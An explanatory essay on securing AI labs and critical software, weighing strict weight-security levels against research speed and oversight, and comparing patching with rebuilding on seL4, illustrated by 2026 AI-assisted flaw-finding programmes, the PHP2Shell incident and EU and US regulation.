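Strict security slows research. At SL5, a researcher who wants to try a small change inside an enclave must wait for somebody to test and sign the code. Laboratories also like to train one model across several data centres, which requires exchanging huge amounts of data. Thiergart and colleagues accept that this may become infeasible, or that staff may have to carry the updates between sites on disks every day. RAND found that the measures most harmful to productivity and collaboration were also the most controversial.

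A laboratory that accepts these delays may fall behind one that doesn't. The Task Force proposes that laboratories prepare early and switch to SL5 only when the danger justifies it. This limits the delays, but an attacker with years to work could steal the weights before the switch, or hide malicious firmware in machines that the laboratory then moves into its new enclave. The theft can't be undone, so a laboratory that waits for clear evidence of danger will probably switch too late.

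The company pays for a data centre's security, but much of the benefit goes to other people whom a stolen model might harm, so a company that considers only its own losses will spend too little. The experts in the 2026 ranking put partnerships between governments and laboratories 6th for importance, partly because public money could then pay for protection that no company can justify commercially.

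Secrecy may be a greater problem for safety. RAND's measures for SL4 include putting leak prevention ahead of the organisation's other goals. Employees in a sealed enclave would work under surveillance and strict agreements, and one who saw a model behave dangerously couldn't take a record of it to anyone outside. Independent testers would need vetting and an escort. Laboratories could reduce the problem by giving outside inspectors permanent access and a protected way to report what they find. Attestation could help the inspectors confirm which model they had tested.

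Security that keeps out a state attacker also protects the developer's power. A company that had automated its research could be most powerful just when outsiders could see least of what it was doing. Peterson and colleagues hoped for many AIs with different owners, but SL5 would help a few owners keep control of the strongest ones. Theft is a poor remedy, because it gives the model to the state with the best spies. Relying on a government for vetting and equipment brings a different risk, because the laboratory will find it hard to refuse that government's requests.

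Requiring two people to approve operations on the weights stops a single rogue employee, but it does little if the company's leaders agree to misuse the model. If one of the two approvers worked for an independent body, the leaders could no longer act in secret, although a state would have one more person to bribe.

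## Should existing software be patched or rebuilt?

Hospitals and power companies have to start from the software they already run, whereas a laboratory preparing for SL5 can put up a new building and order new chips. In 2017, Peterson and colleagues saw existing software as the main obstacle to secure computing. They wrote that, with a few exceptions, engineers had known since the 1960s and 1970s how to build systems that resist most attacks, but that a multi-trillion-dollar body of software already rested on foundations nobody could secure. A new operating system, however secure, initially lacks the applications, drivers and trained staff that make the old one useful.

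They slightly understate how much later researchers had to add. The first proof of a complete general-purpose kernel dates from 2009, and early microkernels were slow. Even so, the techniques were available by 2017, but few companies used them.

Peterson and colleagues explain this with the maxim that someone fleeing a bear only has to outrun the other people. Attackers mostly go after large, established software. A start-up is more likely to fail because its product is bad than because somebody hacks it, so it spends its money on the product and copies the usual security practices. If it used unusual methods, it would also have to retrain every new employee. By the time the company is big enough to attract attackers, it can afford to manage its insecurity without removing the cause.

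### Growing the new system inside the old one

One proposal is to replace existing software by "genetic takeover", a term from biology. The new system grows inside the old one and works alongside it until the new one is common enough to replace the old. Personal computers displaced mainframes in this way, after years of doing different jobs. The proposal also cites earthquake building codes, which let owners keep old houses but require them to add reinforcement when they renovate.

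Suppose a power company wants to move its control software from Linux to seL4. It could go about it gradually:

1. The company runs its existing Linux system, unchanged, in a virtual machine on seL4.
2. It moves the program that holds the passwords into a separate component, which Linux can no longer read.
3. It does the same with the program that sends commands to substations.
4. It replaces other parts whenever they need major work anyway.

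The first step achieves little, but each later one protects something even if the company never finishes.

The three also predicted that existing architectures were "not going to survive" attack software that finds new flaws by itself. Small projects would no longer be safe just because attackers had little interest in them, so secure design would finally be rewarded. The attacks might also destroy so much software that the world economy suffered. They did not expect a major breach to change how organisations approached security, because panicked organisations would put even more effort into familiar methods.

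### Did automated flaw-finding end the old order?

The closest thing to a test came in October 2026 with PHP2Shell, a pair of flaws in PHP, the programming language behind about 70% of websites. ITPro's *The PHP incident offers some important lessons for IT leaders* (2026) reports that researchers at Calif found the flaws with the help of an AI model, although a person decided where to look. Tom's Hardware's *PHP vulnerability post-mortem reveals bug was known two years ago* (2026) explains that when PHP runs out of memory, it jumps straight to its shutdown code, which may treat half-built data as complete. An attacker who controls that data can run programs on the server.

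The UK's National Cyber Security Centre advised anyone who could not install the fix to take their systems offline. As a precaution, London's Metropolitan Police, Dutch government services and Australia's cyber agency took sites down, and Wikipedia took down parts of its own. About three weeks later, according to ITPro, there had been millions of attempted attacks but only a handful of confirmed break-ins, mainly into firewalls whose administration pages were open to the internet. To succeed, an attacker must know the exact version and build of PHP on the server. Other break-ins may still come to light.

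Contrary to Peterson and colleagues' prediction, the software status quo has survived its first year of automated flaw-finding. Their prediction about small projects is holding up better, since AI now searches hundreds of them and attackers scan the whole internet for vulnerable servers. They were also right about the reaction, as nearly everyone responded to PHP2Shell by patching. Whether that was a mistake depends on how well patching works.

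### Flaws found and flaws repaired

Two large repair programmes started in 2026. In April, Anthropic began Project Glasswing, giving about 50 organisations access to its Mythos Preview model to search their own software for security flaws. Anthropic also searches open-source software itself. In June it announced about 150 more members, including suppliers of power, water and healthcare (Anthropic, *Expanding Project Glasswing*, 2026). That month, OpenAI started Patch the Planet with the security company Trail of Bits, whose engineers check every security issue before reporting it and also write fixes (OpenAI, *Patch the Planet*, 2026).

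Anthropic (2026) publishes running totals for its open-source search, and Trail of Bits' *From the maintainers* gives them for Patch the Planet. A maintainer looks after an open-source project and decides which changes to accept.

| Stage | Anthropic's search, 2 November 2026 | Patch the Planet, autumn 2026 |
|---|---|---|
| Projects | 680 with reported flaws | 72 under review |
| Possible flaws, before any check | 37,966 | Not published |
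| Confirmed by outside experts | 6,009 of the 6,376 they reviewed | Not published separately |
| Reported to maintainers | 5,087 | 2,055 |
| Fixes written | Not published | 679 |
| Fixes in the project's own code | 629 | 472 |

Of the flaws reported by Anthropic's search, 12% have been repaired, compared with 23% of those reported by Patch the Planet. Patch the Planet's rate is probably higher because its engineers supply patches, but the projects it works with also volunteered, and some of the issues it reports may be minor. Of Anthropic's reports, 3,225 went to maintainers without an outside check, and some of these may be false alarms.

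There are too few people to check reported flaws and repair them. Anthropic's *Project Glasswing* (2026) says that some maintainers asked the company to report flaws more slowly. Patch the Planet also has a backlog. Exame's *OpenAI acelera busca por falhas, mas correções viram gargalo da defesa* (2026) recorded 1,995 issues and 679 written fixes on 25 October. A later total shows 60 more issues but no more written fixes, although the counter may lag behind the work.

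Companies repair their own code much faster. Mozilla fixed 271 vulnerabilities in one version of Firefox while testing Mythos Preview. Google fixed 1,072 security bugs in two releases of Chrome, more than in the previous 23 combined, according to the newsletter AppSec Santa (2026). These companies pay engineers to do the work and don't have to persuade a volunteer to accept it.

Some of the totals may be unreliable. Garrity (2026), in *The Anthropic Glasswing Receipts Are Starting to Trickle In*, found that Claude rated 91.5% of a set of flaws high or critical, while maintainers gave those ratings to only 51.3% of the same flaws. Garrity also found 202 repaired flaws in Anthropic's detailed ledger when the company's headline figure was 421. Garrity works for VulnCheck, which sells competing information about vulnerabilities, but Anthropic has since corrected some figures itself. Anthropic's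 *About this dashboard* (2026) explains that three totals fell in November, mainly because many reports were duplicates.

Fixing a single flaw can still matter a great deal. OpenAI found a flaw in Firefox, and Mozilla patched it two days before a hacking contest in Berlin. Five of the six teams registered to attack Firefox withdrew, and nobody broke into it. The teams that withdrew had apparently prepared attacks that relied on the same flaw.

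### From a fix to a repaired machine

A fix protects a computer only after someone installs it. Publishing the fix also helps attackers, who can compare the old and new code to find the flaw and then attack machines that still run the old version.

PHP2Shell shows how much the delay in patching depends on who installs the fix. IPinfo's *Hosting Companies Patched PHP2Shell in Two Days. Most Cloud Servers Didn't* (2026) tracked 87,865 websites that did not yet show a fixed version on 22 October, the day after the fix came out.

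| Who installs updates | Fixed after two days | Fixed after two weeks |
|---|---|---|
| The hosting company, for all its customers | 95.6% | 96.4% |
| The owner of each cloud server | 12.5% | 22.7% |

An attacker who needed two days to build an exploit from the fix would have found about 4% of the first group and about 87% of the second still vulnerable. Some Linux distributions install fixes without changing the version number, so some cloud servers that looked vulnerable may already have been patched, even though IPinfo excluded versions labelled as coming from a distribution.

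Many owners had no official update to install. IT-Administrator's *PHP2Shell* (2026) reports that about 24 million of the 43 million PHP services that reveal their version run PHP 8.1 or older. The developers published only corrected source code for some of these versions and released nothing for others. Cybernews' *PHP won’t let admins catch a break* (2026) reports that more than half of the 50 million exposed servers remained unpatched in mid-November.

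Even installing the fix as soon as it was released would have been too late for some systems. Cybernews' *PHP exploitation in full force* (2026) reports that Amazon recorded attempts to exploit the flaws on 17 October, four days before the fix. PHP's developers had known about the underlying problem for two years, but they did not think it urgent and struggled to find a repair that would not break other people's extensions. The organisation behind PHP has one full-time employee and 14 part-time contractors.

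### When a fix breaks something

Each fix changes a working system and may damage it. According to IPinfo, the US Director of National Intelligence said in November that patching had prevented some systems from coming back online during a days-long outage of the NSA's internal network.

Suppose each repair introduces r new flaws on average, which then need repairs of their own. If r is below 1, removing N flaws takes

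N + rN + r²N + … = N ÷ (1 − r) repairs.

At r = 0.5, 1,000 flaws take 2,000 repairs. At r = 1 the work never ends.

Trail of Bits examined more than 130 of its accepted changes and found that 21 had broken something, according to Exame. That puts r, the number of new flaws per repair, at about 0.16 at most, so fixing 1,000 flaws would take about 1,190 repairs at that rate. None of the 21 weakened a security protection, so the rate of new vulnerabilities may be close to zero. However, the company was assessing its own work, and experts had taken part in that work.

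1Password's *How information quality impacts LLMs' ability to patch complex, novel vulnerabilities* (2026) reports much worse results. When AI models received partly incorrect information about difficult flaws, only 26% of their patches removed the flaw without unwanted side effects. Some of the other 74% may simply have failed to work, which would not count towards r. The result is still a good reason to keep experts and thorough tests in the process. Google has not published how often its Chrome fixes broke something, so outsiders can't tell which result is more typical of a large company.

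### In the limit, does the defender win?

Patching removes only the flaws that somebody has found, and the next AI model may find more. Rebuilding could remove whole classes of flaw. Dalrymple (2025), an AI safety researcher better known as davidad, argues in *flexHEG* that if attackers and defenders both reach the limits of their ability, then in software "the defender just wins". He expects AI to make the proofs needed for rebuilding much easier to produce.

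Even a superintelligence can't find a flaw that doesn't exist, and the best possible defender would leave no flaws and prove that none remain. This seems right when people can specify the properties to be proved and the hardware behaves as the proof assumes. Dalrymple is less confident about physical attacks and leaves them out of the claim. The evidence is weaker than the argument, because Dalrymple says that DARPA's HACMS programme, which produced the seL4 helicopter, showed that software can be completely free of exploitable bugs, and the red team's failure to break out doesn't prove that. We also can't infer from a theoretical limit when defenders will reach it. Dalrymple gives writing drivers for Nvidia's graphics cards on seL4 and proving them correct as an example of unfinished work, and AI data centres need those drivers now.

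### What keeps people from using seL4

seL4 is already in use outside the laboratory. The Chinese carmaker NIO has built it into mass-produced electric cars since 2024, and it also runs in an aircraft communication system and in national security systems. But Heiser calls seL4 "the assembly language of OSes". A company has to build or find its own file system, networking and device drivers.

Skills are scarce, as is software. Learning to design a fast and flexible system on seL4 takes years. According to Heiser, most successful users either worked closely with the kernel's creators or hired several graduates of their university. Those routes can't provide enough experts for the world's hospitals.

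LionsOS, which Heiser's group develops, supplies many of the missing parts as small modules with standard connections. The designer picks the modules and fixes in advance which ones may communicate, so nobody has to handle seL4's capabilities directly. Each module does one job for one kind of use. For example, a payment terminal can share a network connection using a simple rule because its programs are known beforehand, whereas a general-purpose system needs complicated rules to share one among unknown programs.

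This makes drivers much shorter. A second-year student wrote an Ethernet driver for LionsOS in 569 lines, while the Linux version has 4,775. For devices without a new driver, LionsOS can run an unmodified Linux driver in a virtual machine, which is a small-scale version of the takeover Peterson and colleagues had in mind. The driver is as buggy as before, and somewhat slower, but seL4 and an IOMMU isolate it from the rest of the system.

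LionsOS fixes everything in advance, so it suits machines that do the same few jobs for years. It is a poor match for office computers, on which people install whatever they need. Sculpt OS, which can also run on seL4, is meant for general use, but its users would still have to give up or adapt familiar programs.

### Objections to rebuilding

Rebuilding is expensive even if proofs cost only a few dollars per line, because a company also has to rewrite its applications, retrain its staff and run both systems until it trusts the new one. The new program has to reproduce undocumented behaviour that customers rely on, much as PHP's repair had to suit existing extensions. Anthropic says that models like Mythos Preview can help rebuild old code in memory-safe languages. That should make rewriting the code cheaper, but someone still has to find out what the old program was supposed to do.

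Some old devices can be neither patched nor rebuilt. A hospital scanner may need software that only its manufacturer can change, and the manufacturer may have stopped supporting it. The hospital can put a small, well-built gateway between the scanner and the network that allows only the messages the scanner needs. This keeps most attackers from reaching the scanner, although a permitted message could still exploit a flaw in it.

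AI may also add flaws faster than it removes them. In 2025 CodeRabbit, a company that sells code review, compared 470 open-source changes and found 1.7 times as many problems in AI-generated ones as in human ones. Suppose a team used to add 100 flaws a year. If AI lets it write five times as much code with 1.7 times as many flaws per line, it will add 850 a year, and the team must fix flaws more than eight times as fast to keep pace.

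Models have improved since 2025, and teams can use them to search new code before release. OpenAI's researchers found three flaws in Chrome, and Chrome's developers repaired them within days of introducing them. The growth in code also strengthens the case for rebuilding in one respect, because a team that has its AI write new code in Rust can avoid most memory errors without touching the old code. Google took the same approach with Android by writing new code in Rust.

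### Who has reason to pay?

The people who could prevent a flaw often don't suffer from it. If a hospital has to close because of insecure software, its patients bear much of the harm and the software's maker may lose nothing. Buyers also can't easily tell whether software is secure, so a company that spends more on security may not be able to charge more.

Open-source projects have even less money. In *Open-source maintainers have thankless—but essential—jobs*, Higgins quotes Vlad Korsunsky of the security company Tenable, who points out that many projects begin with one person solving a personal problem. Nobody plans for businesses to depend on them. AI companies now provide some help. OpenAI has promised $1 billion in subsidised access over six months to essential services and organisations with few resources, but Exame stresses that this is access to tools, not cash. Such help is useful,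 but it is also good publicity, so it may end while the software is still in use.

Law can move the cost to manufacturers. The EU's Cyber Resilience Act, adopted in 2024, covers most hardware and software sold in Europe and takes effect in stages:

- Since 11 September 2026, manufacturers have had to report a flaw that attackers are exploiting within 24 hours of learning of it, with more detail within 72 hours.
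- From 11 December 2027, new products must reach the market without known exploitable vulnerabilities and with secure default settings. Manufacturers must provide security updates for at least five years, unless people will use the product for a shorter time. Fines can reach €15 million or 2.5% of worldwide turnover, whichever is higher.

The act doesn't require memory-safe languages or proofs, so a manufacturer can comply by patching. But as AI makes flaws easier to find, more of them become known, and five years of repairs become more expensive. That gives manufacturers a reason to build products that need fewer repairs. The act mostly exempts products already on the market in 2027, though the duty to report still applies to them. It also exempts open-source projects that don't sell anything, and it leaves medical devices and cars to other laws.

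New EU liability rules cover products that reach the market after 9 December 2026. They treat software as a product, and a missing security update can count as a defect. People who suffer injury or property damage can claim compensation from the manufacturer, but businesses can't use these rules to recover their losses.

The US relies more on its power as a customer, but has used that power less lately. Federal agencies used to require suppliers to declare that they followed secure development practices. In January 2026 the White House budget office dropped that general requirement and left the decision to each agency. US agencies have urged software makers to publish plans for moving to memory safety, but following that advice is voluntary. The government is stricter with its own machines. After confirming attacks on PHP, the US cyber agency CISA gave federal agencies three days to protect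 themselves.

### A hospital, a power grid and a cloud provider

The right mix of patching and rebuilding depends on what an organisation runs and who is able to change it.

| | Hospital | Power grid | Cloud provider |
|---|---|---|---|
| Typical equipment | Many kinds of device from many makers | Controllers that do a few fixed jobs for decades | Huge numbers of similar servers |
| Who can change the software | Often only the manufacturer | The operator, with its suppliers | Its own engineers |
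| Cost of an interruption | Delayed treatment | Possible power cuts | Small, if customers' work can move to other servers |
| Sensible first step | Have a supplier manage updates, and put old devices behind gateways | Rebuild the gateways, then each controller when it needs replacing | Patch within days, and rebuild the parts that separate customers |

Hospitals have the least power to rebuild the software they use. They can insist on long support when they buy new equipment, and in the US, makers of new connected medical devices have had to submit a plan for security updates since 2023. Neither measure helps with older equipment, such as a scanner bought in 2015.

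The grid is the best candidate for gradual replacement because its computers do fixed jobs, which suits a system like LionsOS. Peterson and colleagues considered capability-based upgrades to grid software by far the most urgent of their recommendations. Operators have good reason to patch slowly, since a failed update could cut off the power. North American standards give operators of important equipment up to 35 days to assess a new patch and another 35 to install it or plan another protection. Attackers began using the PHP flaws before a patch was available.

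Cloud providers can spread the cost of rebuilding over millions of customers, and some have started to rebuild. Amazon wrote Firecracker, its software for running small virtual machines, in Rust. But Claude models found a serious flaw in it that could let a virtual machine write outside its permitted memory, according to Anthropic's list. Rebuilt software still needs patches, though probably far fewer. Providers also secure only the software they manage. Only 12.5% of sites on one group of cloud servers had the PHP fix after two days, and that group included servers at Amazon, where customers had to install the fix themselves.
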